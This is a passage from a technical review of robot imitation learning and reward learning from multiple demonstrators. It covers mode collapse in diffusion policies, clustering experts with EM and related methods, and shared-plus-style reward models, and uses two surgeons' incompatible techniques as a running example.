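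In a last test, Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, which leaves only one action per observation. Flow still beat regression by 72% to 64%, but the gap was less than half as large as with the original human demonstrations (78% to 58%). Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden modes may be present. A network's behaviour may also be easier for another network to copy than a person's is. Still, flow keeps an advantage when there are no modes to capture, which Pan and colleagues attribute to adding noise in training and refining the action in several supervised steps. A two-step policy with both properties performed about as well as flow, although it was not designed to learn a distribution.

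Regression did not always average the demonstrations, either. In a simulated kitchen where demonstrators did the chores in different orders, the regression policy's order varied about as much as the flow policy's over 1,000 runs. Pan and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations covering the possible observations only thinly. Two demonstrators rarely record conflicting actions from nearly the same observation, so the network can fit both by switching abruptly between them as the observation changes. This avoids the obstacle, but if the demonstrators are experts with different techniques, which expert the robot follows depends on some incidental detail of the scene.

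### Balanced data, one direction

Those results leave open whether a diffusion policy keeps two modes when the data clearly contain both. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a test with no obvious reason to favour either mode. They started Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good, and paired every demonstration in each training batch with its mirror image. They trained ten policies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, and ran each policy 50 times.

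Each of the ten policies went mostly in one direction. On average, a policy went in its main direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never went the other way. The main direction differed between seeds, so the task did not favour either.

The method could have kept both clockwise and anticlockwise pushes. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise-removal rule directly from the demonstrations, and it produced the two directions about equally often. Given 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average.

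Their explanation is that standard training pairs each action with noise at random. Noisy versions of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes look alike, so for much of the process of turning noise into an action, the best prediction is an average of the two. The network has to learn exactly where the predictions should separate, but it learns this too weakly. Small chance effects in training then lead it to turn nearly all of the noise into pushes in one direction.

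The pattern held on harder tasks. In two simulated tasks, each with four equally good methods, one method never appeared in the test runs. A real humanoid robot learned to put a banana on a plate and a can in a bin from demonstrations split equally between its hands, but it always used the same hand for a given task.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing actions with nearby noise, so that each direction gets its own region of the noise. In Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of runs with no loss of performance. The humanoid used both hands equally, but its success fell from 75% to 60% with the banana and from 100% to 90% with the can. These figures come from one training run per method and few attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But results from a simulated task also show that a policy can include an expert's technique and still perform it badly.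 When the pairing restored a missing way of rotating an object, that way succeeded only 40% of the time.

### When several modes survive

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, found a case in which a flow policy kept both modes. They also suggest that the standard benchmarks revealed so little because their demonstrations mostly show only one way to act. Using a clustering method, they estimated that typical states in each dataset had between 1.0 and 1.25 modes for Push-T, the kitchen and the other simulated benchmarks.

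For contrast, the researchers deliberately built a task with two modes. A surgical robot had to grasp artificial bowel tissue on either side of a sensitive spot, and they recorded 45 demonstrations for each side. They ran each policy 20 times. The regression policy grasped the sensitive spot every time. A flow policy used both sides equally and succeeded 19 times, grasping the sensitive spot once. Another policy learned to use only one side and still succeeded 17 times, while a third used both sides almost equally but succeeded only 13 times. With 20 runs per policy, these results are weak evidence about whether keeping both modes improves success, but averaging the modes clearly led to failure.

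Keeping modes can also produce some blends. Datres and colleagues prove that the number of modes to which a policy gives a probability above τ is at most

1 + C(τ) × L / Δ

where Δ is the smallest distance between modes, C(τ) depends only on τ, and L measures how sharply the action can change when the noise changes slightly. The limit itself is loose, since C is about 545 at τ = 1%, but the geometry behind it matters. A continuous map from noise to actions has to cross the gap between left and right somewhere. Either the crossing is very steep, or a noticeable share of the noise produces actions in the gap. In navigation tasks with two or four routes, the flow policy succeeded in over 90% of runs. In tasks with 16 routes, it found nearly all of them but succeeded in fewer than half of its runs. When the researchers moved the noise gradually from one route's region to another's, roughly half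 of the points along the way gave invalid paths.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, attribute lost modes, meaning valid actions the policy fails to reproduce, to the way researchers record data. When a demonstrator could take any of several actions, the recording pairs the observation with only the one taken, and a large enough network memorises that pair. In an artificial task with four valid actions for every observation, they kept the total at 1,000 recorded actions and varied how many belonged to each observation. With one action per observation, the policy produced only one of the valid actions at each training observation. With 100 per observation, it produced all four about equally often. With 100,000 recorded actions in total, one per observation was enough, because the policy learned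 from neighbouring observations instead of memorising.

Another experiment simulated a robot unloading boxes from a truck. The researchers could pause the simulation and ask the demonstrator, a planning program, for ten alternative actions from the same position. The resulting policy matched the demonstrator's range of choices more closely than one trained on ordinary recordings, but collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation. Surgeons can't rewind an operation on a patient to try alternatives. An easier version might be to pause a recording and ask several surgeons what they would do next, although nobody would see the results of those choices.

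Memorising single actions doesn't seem to explain the ten Push-T policies, because their data included many demonstrations in both directions from the same starting position. Plenty of data at the point of choice appears to help, as it did in the navigation tasks, but it isn't always enough. The length of training also matters. As training went on, Zhang and colleagues saw policies concentrate on fewer modes, and Chew Chia and colleagues saw actions become less diverse. In one of Datres and colleagues' block-pushing tasks, a flow policy completed the pushes in varied orders after 200 passes through the data, but in only one order after 1,000.

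### Demonstrations from several people

Researchers built most of these modes deliberately by mirroring recordings or assigning sides. Data from several real operators is messier. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues in which 300 demonstrations from six operators led to lower success than 200 from one experienced operator. It also notes that the six varied in proficiency, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm came from poor skill and how much from good but incompatible habits.

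*Geometric Entropy* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because it varies the shape of the demonstrated paths. Three people recorded demonstrations for a robot arm at five levels of variety, with 100 for each combination tested. Some variety could help, but beyond a certain level the policies chose the wrong strategy or blended incompatible ones, especially close to contact with an object. The better a policy had learned a task, the less variety it could handle.

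A possible remedy is to remove only the differences that don't matter. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) treats differences in operators' paths as strategies worth keeping and differences in their speed as noise. Removing the speed differences improved performance significantly. Treating speed as noise is reasonable for moving objects, but speed can be part of a technique. A surgeon using a heated instrument may move quickly because heat spreads while the tip stays in place.

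### When the modes are techniques

For Surgeons A and B, a policy that settles on one mode has an advantage over a pooled reward because it keeps each instrument paired with its own distance from the bile duct. Ke and colleagues similarly favoured collapsing to one mode, arguing that the demonstrators have already shown what the resulting behaviour looks like.

But the choice between the surgeons may have depended on the random seed. If an engineer retrains the system on the same recordings with a different seed, it could switch from A's technique to B's, and a hospital that had tested the earlier version would know little about the new one. The engineer might not notice, because measured overall success can stay the same when the technique changes. A particular patient may also need the lost technique. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for robots whose preferred route is blocked, and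 scar tissue could similarly block a surgeon's preferred route.

A policy that keeps both modes chooses between them at random during the operation, depending on the starting noise, rather than during training. It may also choose more than once. The robot in the tissue experiment predicted ten movements, carried out two and then sampled again. This causes little trouble at an obstacle, because once the car has moved left, the observation shows that it should keep going left. With surgical techniques, the observation may not show which one is in use. That robot observed only the position of the instrument's tip and whether its gripper was open. A policy trained on both surgeons with only that information couldn't tell whether the instrument was hot, so a new sample could bring a heated tip to B's distance of two millimetres.

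Better observations would remove that danger but not the arbitrary choice. If the recordings are labeled with the surgeons' names, an engineer can avoid both problems by training on one surgeon's recordings and discarding the rest, or by conditioning the policy on the name. If they aren't labeled, someone first has to work out which recordings belong together.

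## Simulated experts: sorting demonstrators into groups

Clustering infers from the recordings themselves which ones belong together. If it separates Surgeon A's recordings from Surgeon B's, every operation in A's group combines heat with five millimetres, and no operation in B's group has either. Neither group's reward then leads to heat at two millimetres, even though no feature describes that combination. Most tests of clustering use simulated experts because researchers who wrote the experts' rewards can check whether an algorithm recovers them.

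### Guess, sort, refit

An engineer who knew the groups could fit the rewards, and one who knew the rewards could sort the recordings. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with neither. It guesses K rewards, sorts the recordings by how well each reward explains them, refits the rewards and repeats. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, credit Babes and colleagues with first using EM for inverse reinforcement learning, in 2011. In each round, demonstration i gets a weight in group k of

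u_ik = ρ_k p(τ_i | θ_k) / Σ ρ_j p(τ_i | θ_j)

where p(τ_i | θ_k) is the probability of the demonstration under group k's reward, ρ_k is the group's current share of all demonstrations, and the sum runs over every group j. The group's new share is the average of its weights. Its new reward is the one that best fits all the demonstrations, each counted according to its weight.

Suppose a demonstration has a log-likelihood of −3 under the first group's reward and −5 under the second's. If the groups have equal shares, its weight in the first group is e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−5) ≈ 0.88. The refit counts 88% of the demonstration towards the first reward and 12% towards the second. If the first group's share were a fifth, the weight would drop to 0.65, so it takes stronger evidence to assign a demonstration to a rare technique.

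EM can separate the two drivers who keep gaps of 1.0 and 2.5 seconds. Suppose the initial guesses for the two rewards peak at 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, each with a fixed standard deviation of half a second. In the first round, each driver's recordings get a weight of about 0.82 in the nearer group, and the refit moves the peaks to 1.27 and 2.23. The next round moves them to 1.08 and 2.42, and the peaks eventually settle about 0.02 seconds from the drivers' actual gaps. But if both guesses start at the same point, every recording gets a weight of one half in each group, so both refits give the pooled average of 1.75 seconds and further rounds change nothing.

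### Why the starting point matters

Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. Snoswell and colleagues reduce this risk with a warm start. They cluster the demonstrations by their features, using a standard method that does not involve rewards, then fit a reward to each cluster and run EM from there.

The test used a simulated traveller who crosses a grid and prefers one of three kinds of terrain. Each of the 100 random maps came with 100 demonstrations. EM took an average of 17.2 rounds from random guesses and 3.4 from the warm start. The average grouping error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.13 from random guesses and 0.03 from the warm start, which was about the same as for a method that knew the right groups. Yet the models from both starts fitted new demonstrations almost equally well. An engineer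 with real recordings usually sees only the fit, so a bad grouping could easily go unnoticed.

The warm start's guarantee holds only if typical demonstrations from different groups have clearly different features. Snoswell and colleagues found that this condition failed badly in GPS recordings of taxi trips in Porto. On these trips, the simplest version of the warm start took slightly longer than starting from random guesses, but a version that fitted a proper reward to each initial cluster still finished sooner. Most starts led to similar rewards, with 85–90% of drivers apparently preferring roads with higher speed limits. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows the right groups for these drivers.

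### Choosing the number of groups

EM requires the number of groups to be set in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers. One can compare the resulting fits on held-out demonstrations or with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra parameter. In the terrain test, the fit revealed little about the grouping, so such comparisons call for some caution.

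The Chinese restaurant process lets the number grow with the data. Its name comes from a picture of customers who either join an occupied table or start a new one. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for demonstrations. Before looking at what a demonstration contains, the algorithm gives it these probabilities:

P(join group k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)

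P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

M is the number of demonstrations, M_k is the number of others already in group k, and α controls how readily new groups form. If ten other demonstrations form groups of seven and three, and α is 1, the probabilities are 64% for joining the larger group, 27% for joining the smaller one and 9% for starting a new one. The algorithm then multiplies each probability by how well that group's reward explains the demonstration, so a demonstration that fits neither existing group can start its own.

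Bighashdel and colleagues tested how assuming the wrong number of groups affects imitation by simulating one to six different rewards on a grid, with 16 demonstrations of each. Fixing the number at two or five made imitation worse when the true number was different. The adaptive method was less sensitive to the true number.

The engineer still has to set α. With three true rewards, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced too few groups and higher values too many, and both hurt performance. The process also tends to produce more groups as recordings accumulate. With α at 1, the formula alone gives an expected 5.2 groups among 100 demonstrations and 7.5 among 1,000, although recording more operations doesn't give surgeons more techniques. Clear differences in the data can outweigh this tendency, but subtle ones may not.

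### Sorting by behaviour first

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, February 2026) separates grouping the recordings from learning the rewards, which EM does together. Its method, CoMI-IRL, first trains a neural network to summarise each recording as a point, so that recordings with similar movements lie close together. It then links neighbouring points, looks for densely connected groups, and finally learns a reward for each group. The engineer doesn't supply the number of groups and can inspect them before fitting any reward.

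Mone and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots with three or six intended behaviours, using 100 demonstrations of each behaviour and five random seeds. They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier method that must be given the number of groups and a few labelled examples. The table shows how closely the recovered groups matched the intended ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what random grouping would give.

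| Robot (intended groups) | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Pusher (6) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (6) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The new method's advantage is largest when the older one has the wrong number of groups. But some of these tasks were easy. On Hopper and Pusher, ordinary clustering of the raw recordings also scored perfectly when it had the right number of groups.

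CoMI-IRL's lowest score, 0.63 on Reacher, is its most interesting result for technique. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. The researchers intended six groups, one for each target, but the method found twelve because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Separating these two techniques counts as an error in the score.

Separating the techniques also let the engineer choose an elbow position, because CoMI-IRL produced one policy for each position at every target. Ess-InfoGAIL mostly produced only one position per target, and at one target that position varied widely between training runs.

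A reward learned from elbow-up recordings wrongly penalises elbow-down movements, since the true reward depended only on the fingertip's distance from the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a perfect match, the elbow-up and elbow-down rewards were on average 0.71 away from the true one. Scoring each movement by whichever of the two rewards was higher reduced the distance to 0.54. The same rule could suit the surgeons, as it would accept heat at five millimetres or scissors at two, and would reject heat at two millimetres as long as both surgeons' rewards scored that low.

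CoMI-IRL can also find too many groups. When Mone and colleagues held back some behaviours and added them later, it found four or five groups on the three robots that had only three intended behaviours. On Walker, it split the new behaviour into a large group and a small one, and the policy learned from the small group was less reliable.

### Groups from rankings

Sorting raises a different problem when experts compare performances instead of demonstrating. Suppose half of the experts rank three techniques X, Y and Z, from best to worst, as XYZ, and the other half rank them ZYX. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them YZX and half XZY. Anonymous pairwise answers therefore cannot distinguish these two populations, but full rankings can, because everyone's second choice is Y in one and Z in the other.

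This is why Myers and colleagues ask experts to rank several trajectories at once. They model a ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks a favourite with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, then picks a favourite from what remains, and so on. Building on a 2016 theorem by Zhao and colleagues, they show that enough rankings of n items can almost always identify M groups if

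M ≤ ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six items are enough for two groups, and eight are enough for six. Linking several pairwise answers to the same rater can also help, but Myers and colleagues wanted to allow for people whose preferences change with the situation.

The simulation used 100 pairs of experts, with each pair ranking six trajectories 15 times. A two-reward model's error fell as it received more rankings. A single-reward model typically did not improve, and its average error grew because it failed badly when the two experts differed greatly. On a simulated lunar lander, choosing each set of trajectories to be as informative as possible required about 35% less data than choosing sets at random.

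A study with 24 people found a similar saving. With each request, participants were told whether to land the craft softly or keep it in the air, but the algorithm was not. In another study, 13 pairs of people ranked ways of shelving the banana, and the saving was only about 10%, probably because the task was simpler.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces POPL, a method that doesn't use explicit groups during training. POPL keeps a pool of candidate rewards or policies. It shuffles the experts' comparisons, goes through them in order and discards every candidate that gets the current comparison wrong. If all the remaining candidates get it wrong, they all stay. One survivor goes into the next pool, and the process repeats with new shuffles until that pool is full. POPL then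 makes small random changes to the candidates and starts again.

If a shuffle begins with several comparisons from people who favour Surgeon A's technique, only candidates that agree with those comparisons remain. Later comparisons that contradict A's technique have little effect, because no remaining candidate gets them right. Another shuffle may begin with comparisons from B's supporters and select a different candidate. A compromise that only partly satisfies each side tends to drop out early. After training, a small sample of comparisons from one group is enough to pick a suitable reward from the pool.

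Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues repeated the simulation in which raters disagree about options above 0.8. POPL recovered a suitable reward for each group, using samples 2% of the size of the training set to choose them. A Bayesian method that also keeps many candidates served only one group. In a grid world where two groups preferred different doors, POPL produced policies for both doors, while a comparison method served only one group. On simulated robot arms, where one group favoured fast movements and the other slow, safe ones, POPL's best policy for each group tended to outperform the alternatives.

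Keeping a whole reward for each group preserves the link between a rater's opinions, which is lost when each option gets its own distribution of scores. Suppose half of the raters like heat and dislike working at two millimetres, and the other half feel the reverse. Separate distributions show that raters disagree about each choice, but not that the same people hold both opinions. They therefore can't distinguish heat at five millimetres, which suits one half on both counts and the other on neither, from heat at two, which gives each half one thing it likes and one it dislikes.

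The theory behind POPL assumes that nobody makes mistakes. A mistaken judgement near the start of a shuffle can eliminate the right candidate, although that candidate may survive other shuffles. POPL still helped with real human judgements of chatbot answers, which mixed ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The failure rate on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers fell from 25.1% with a standard reward model to 17.6% with POPL, but accuracy on helpfulness also fell, from 68.2% to 66.1%.

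### How much to pool

Park and colleagues recommend clustering people when there is too little data to learn a reward for each person, because a group supplies more data than one person, and pooling data within a group adds less bias than pooling everyone's.

Suppose ten drivers prefer gaps of around 1.0 second and ten prefer around 2.5. Drivers within each group differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and single recordings vary by 0.5 seconds around a driver's own preference. With five recordings per driver, the typical error is 0.76 seconds if the engineer pools all twenty drivers, 0.22 if each driver gets a separate estimate, and 0.12 if each group gets one estimate. With 25 recordings per driver, group and separate estimates do equally well, and with more, separate estimates are better. This assumes the engineer sorts every driver into the right group, which is harder with few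 recordings.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar crossover with a method called PREC. PREC first learns to represent a robot's movements from everyone's recordings, ignoring their ratings. It then uses a version of EM to sort users into groups and learn a reward for each group from clips that users labelled good or bad. PREC combines all of a user's labels, which makes the sorting more certain. If one label favours a group by two units of log-likelihood, the user's weight in that group is 0.88, and with five such labels it exceeds 0.9999.

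The researchers simulated 30 users of four walking, running or hopping robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as posture, energy use and a regular gait. Using 50 labels per user, the researchers scored how well the groups separated users with different weights, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64, barely above the best alternative's 0.62, but with five groups it scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27. The alternatives estimated each user's preferences separately before grouping the users, so errors from sparse data carried over into the groups.

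On the hopping robot, PREC clearly beat both full pooling and individual rewards when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, individual rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. Full pooling did surprisingly well for the least satisfied 30% of users when labels were scarce, but their satisfaction fell sharply as labels increased from 100 to 500.

Kim and colleagues also argue that a few reward models are easier to validate than one per person. They give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Testing five policies instead of thirty makes accountability more practical as well as reducing cost. PREC therefore lets the company deploying the robot set the number of groups. This makes sense when users differ mainly in taste. But if surgeons use three incompatible techniques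 and the budget allows only two groups, one group will mix techniques, which might be unsafe.

To keep small groups stable, PREC has every user also contribute to the other groups' rewards at 5% of the normal weight. If the same rule were applied to equal numbers of recordings from Surgeons A and B, with only "heated" and "five millimetres" as features, about 5% of B's group would be heated. Because the fitted reward treats the two features as independent, about 4.5% of operations sampled from it would combine heat with two millimetres. That is much better than the 25% from full pooling, but still far too many for an operating theatre. Once the groups are stable, an engineer could refit each one using only its own members' recordings.

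Small groups are also a problem for fully separate rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that an earlier method, which learns a separate reward for each group and then optimises for the worst-off group, performs poorly when that group is a minority. Learning what the groups have in common improved the win rate by up to 20% in language tasks.

### What a cluster may represent

In these simulations, every demonstrator in a group usually pursues the same reward competently in similar conditions. A good score shows that the algorithm can find such groups if they exist. Real recordings also differ because of the patient, the road or the demonstrator's skill, and a clustering algorithm may sort by whichever difference is largest. Sorting by behaviour seems especially likely to do this, because it groups similar movements whatever their cause. Mone and colleagues acknowledge that their groups still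 need testing with users and real data.

A cluster of slow operations performed far from the bile duct, for example, could reflect Surgeon A's technique, scar tissue in the patients, or trainees' inexperience. Hospital records could help distinguish these explanations. If surgeons' recordings fall into the cluster only when the patient has scar tissue, the cluster probably reflects difficult cases. If trainees' recordings stop falling into it as they gain experience, it more likely reflects skill. Without such records, an engineer could easily mistake inexperience for a technique and give it its own reward.

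People who switch techniques are also hard to group. PREC ultimately places each user in one group, so if a surgeon uses heat on some patients and scissors on others, the group's reward would be learned from both techniques. Sorting individual recordings avoids this, but leaves much less evidence for each decision.

There may also be no separate groups to find. Some of Kim and colleagues' simulated populations had preferences spread at random, and PREC still divided them into as many groups as the researchers requested. *PIPE*, by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, works on image generation and instead describes each person's reward as a weighted combination of several basic user types, so people can fall anywhere between them. This suits tastes that vary gradually, such as a preferred following distance, but it suits Surgeons A and B less well, because a surgeon halfway between them might use heat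 at three and a half millimetres.

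## Simulations and user trials: one shared reward plus a term for each expert

When engineers sort experts into groups and learn a separate reward for each, they have to relearn what all the experts have in common every time. Surgeons A and B disagree about heat and distance, but both keep bleeding low and avoid tearing the gallbladder. Conditioning learns these shared preferences once, from everybody's recordings, and gives the reward an extra input to account for the differences. One form adds a personal term for each expert to a shared reward. In the other, a model infers a short code for each person from a few examples and computes the reward from that code.

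### A task reward and a style reward

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, write the reward behind style i as

R_i = R_0 + α_i S_i

R_0 is the task reward shared by all styles, S_i is the reward specific to style i, and α_i is a weight that the engineer sets in advance. In tennis, R_0 would reward winning the point, and S_i would reward rushing to the net if that were the player's style. The method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), needs a style label on every demonstration.

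MSRD trains a policy and a classifier against each other. For each style, the policy π_i imitates the recordings, and the classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert and not from the policy:

D_i(s, a) = exp(R_i(s, a)) / (exp(R_i(s, a)) + π_i(a | s))

Training can improve the classifier only by changing the reward. The reward therefore rises for actions typical of the expert and falls for actions typical only of the policy. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps repeat. The reward networks maximise

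Σ_i [E_expert log D_i + E_policy log(1 − D_i) − α_i E‖S_i‖]

where the last term penalises large style rewards. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by assuming that every expert puts the task before the style.

### What the penalty decides

Suppose two drivers' rewards differ only in the weight they put on the gap to the car in front, which is 4 for one driver and 2 for the other. A shared weight of 0 with style terms of 4 and 2 reproduces both drivers, and so does a shared weight of 10 with style terms of −6 and −8. Each driver's total is the same in every such split, so no recording can distinguish them, and only the penalty on the style terms can. If the penalty is the sum of the squared style terms, it equals (4 − w)² + (2 − w)² for a shared weight of w. This is lowest at w = 3, where the style terms are +1 and −1.

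The split also depends on the penalty. Chen and colleagues' printed formula penalizes the size of the style term, not its square. The total penalty is then |4 − w| + |2 − w|, which is 2 for every w between 2 and 4, so 3 is no better than any other value in that range. If a third driver also has a weight of 2, the unsquared penalty gives a shared weight of 2, the median, while the squared one gives about 2.7, the mean. With either penalty, the "task" is a kind of average that depends on which drivers are in the data.

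This does no harm as long as the car drives in one of the recorded styles, because the totals of 4 and 2 are still correct. It matters when someone uses the shared reward alone, perhaps as a default for a new passenger. For the surgeons, suppose A gives a weight of +1 to heat and +1 to the longer distance, and B gives −1 to each. The shared weights are then zero, so the shared reward gives all four combinations the same score, including heat at two millimetres. A's total is still highest for heat at five millimetres, and B's for scissors at two.

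If all the experts have a bad habit, it goes into the shared reward. Suppose both drivers put a weight of 1 on rolling through stop signs. The split with the smallest penalty puts all of that weight in the shared reward, so everyone who later uses the system gets the habit as part of the task. Adding drivers helps only if some of them stop. With nine who roll through and one who stops, the squared penalty gives rolling through a shared weight of 0.9 and records the careful driver's stopping as a personal style of −0.9.

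### The pendulum and the table tennis robot

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on a simulated pendulum that a cart has to keep upright, using 20 balancing styles. The shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for a single reward learned from the pooled data with the same kind of training. For a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89. Sharing data also improved the learned style rewards. On the pendulum, their average correlation with the true ones was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when each was learned only from recordings of its own style.

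The pendulum was a favourable case, though. The researchers generated the 20 styles by rewarding policies for differing from one another, and some leaned left while others leaned right. These leanings roughly cancel, so what the styles had in common was close to the real task. If all 20 had leaned left, the shared reward would presumably have peaked to the left too.

In the trial on a real robot, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. They learned each stroke from a video, and the researchers kept only recordings in which the ball went back over the net and the movement resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The shared reward captured something about success, averaging 1.48 on successful returns and 1.28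 on the same recordings altered to show a failed return.

But each style term represented a stroke rather than a person, and every student was told to play every stroke. The trial is decent evidence that splitting the reward this way can keep three known techniques apart on a physical robot. That is roughly what a hospital would want if it already knew who used heat and who used scissors. The trial provides little evidence that the method can find the ways in which ten people differ.

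### Demonstrators who arrive one at a time

Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, removed the need for labels. Their method, DMSRD, takes demonstrations in the order in which they arrive and first tries to explain each one as a mixture of the policies it already has:

μ(s) = Σ w_j μ_j(s)

Here μ_j(s) is the average action of policy j in situation s, and the weights w_j are nonnegative and add up to one. If the mixture behaves enough like the new demonstrator, DMSRD stores only the weights. Otherwise, it learns a new style and keeps either that style or the mixture, whichever matches the demonstrator more closely.

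On the pendulum, where a perfect score is zero, DMSRD's policies averaged −38.5 and MSRD's averaged −166.4. On a simulated lunar lander, DMSRD also scored better than MSRD on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its flights were no closer to the demonstrations.

A mixture of this kind averages actions, which can make a policy hit an obstacle that its demonstrators passed on either side. DMSRD partly guards against this by accepting a mixture only if the result resembles what a real demonstrator did. The protection depends on how strict the engineer makes that test. In the largest experiment, DMSRD explained 100 demonstrations with five styles in one run and nine in another. However, the researchers had made 95 of those demonstrations by mixing five base policies at random, so the result doesn't show that human experts are mixtures of one another.

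Jayanthi and colleagues also note that the shared reward may be biased if the first demonstrators are too similar. DMSRD fits a shared reward only once it has two styles, but two surgeons from the same teaching hospital could supply those two styles and still share most of their habits.

### When the demonstrators are also imperfect

MSRD assumes that every demonstrator is nearly optimal. Xue, Chen and Gombolay's *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (2025) drops that assumption but keeps the split between a shared reward and individual terms. Its method, REPRESENT, learns a rough policy and reward for each style, adds increasing noise to the policy, and fits a curve to the drop in its score. It then trains the final rewards on these curves, which show how performance worsens within a style, so the rewards can also guide a policy to outperform the demonstrators. Because each style has its own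 curve, REPRESENT does not treat a different technique as a worse one.

The table shows how well the policies performed on the one-legged robot, where a higher score means faster forward movement.

| Source of the behaviour | Style 1 | Style 2 | Shared reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (average of both styles in the last column) | 1,198 | 1,588 | 1,393 |
| MSRD | 1,149 | 1,443 | – |
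| REPRESENT | 1,316 | 2,893 | 1,692 |
| REPRESENT without the style penalty | 1,090 | 2,269 | 1,785 |

Removing the penalty made the shared policy about 5% better and both style policies about a fifth worse, so the penalty affects behaviour as well as how the reward is divided between the shared and style terms. More surprisingly, the second style beat the shared reward by 71%. Adding the style should not have helped so much if the shared reward captured the task and the style term captured only taste, so some of what made the second style fast had evidently ended up in its style term. In a simulated kitchen, where people used a keyboard to make a robot move a kettle, the shared reward did better than either style.

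REPRESENT also trains each style's reward to score the other styles' recordings lower. That makes styles easier to tell apart, but surgeon B's reward would learn to mark down A's technique even if B has nothing against it. Xue and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, using labelled styles and mostly just two at a time.

*Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) penalises disagreement more directly. Its method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, gives every expert a separate reward for each criterion, such as speed or safety. A penalty on the differences between experts' rewards pushes them towards "reward consensus", where experts score each criterion in much the same way and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. The method can then act on a balance of priorities that no expert demonstrated. Another network estimates the priorities behind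 unlabelled recordings. With full labels, the method came close to expert performance. For Surgeons A and B, consensus on safety is possible only if the safety score can depend on the instrument. Two millimetres is a sound distance for scissors, but a single score for both instruments would be wrong for one of them.

### Inferring a code from a few answers

A passenger has usually demonstrated nothing and has no label. Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced in 2024, needs only a few comparisons from each person. An encoder network reads the answers and produces a bell curve over a short list of numbers, the code z. A second network computes the reward r(s, z) from the situation and the code, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns rewards into predicted answers.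 Training maximises

E[log P(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

where y is another answer from the same person, q is the encoder's bell curve and p is a standard one centred on zero. The first term favours codes that predict what the person will say next. The second charges for any departure from the standard curve, so someone whose answers reveal little gets a code close to everyone else's. Nobody has to tell the encoder what kinds of people there are, only which answers came from the same person.

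Comparisons do not determine the scale of a reward. The learned scale varied widely from code to code, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the option's average chance of beating other options under the same code. This is again a Borda count, but for a single person, so one group can't outvote another. The count still depends on which options are in the data.

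In a simulated maze, users wanted the robot to go to different places. The pooled reward led the robot to a wrong goal, while variational preference learning did about as well as a policy that was given each user's goal. Choosing the questions carefully halved the number needed. The next table shows how often a reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted which of two answers a user would prefer.

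| Test data | Pooled reward | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, only pairs that divide the two users | 63% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 95% | 100% |
| Chatbot answers, two kinds of user | 50% | 75% |
| Chatbot answers, four kinds of user | 53% | 61% |

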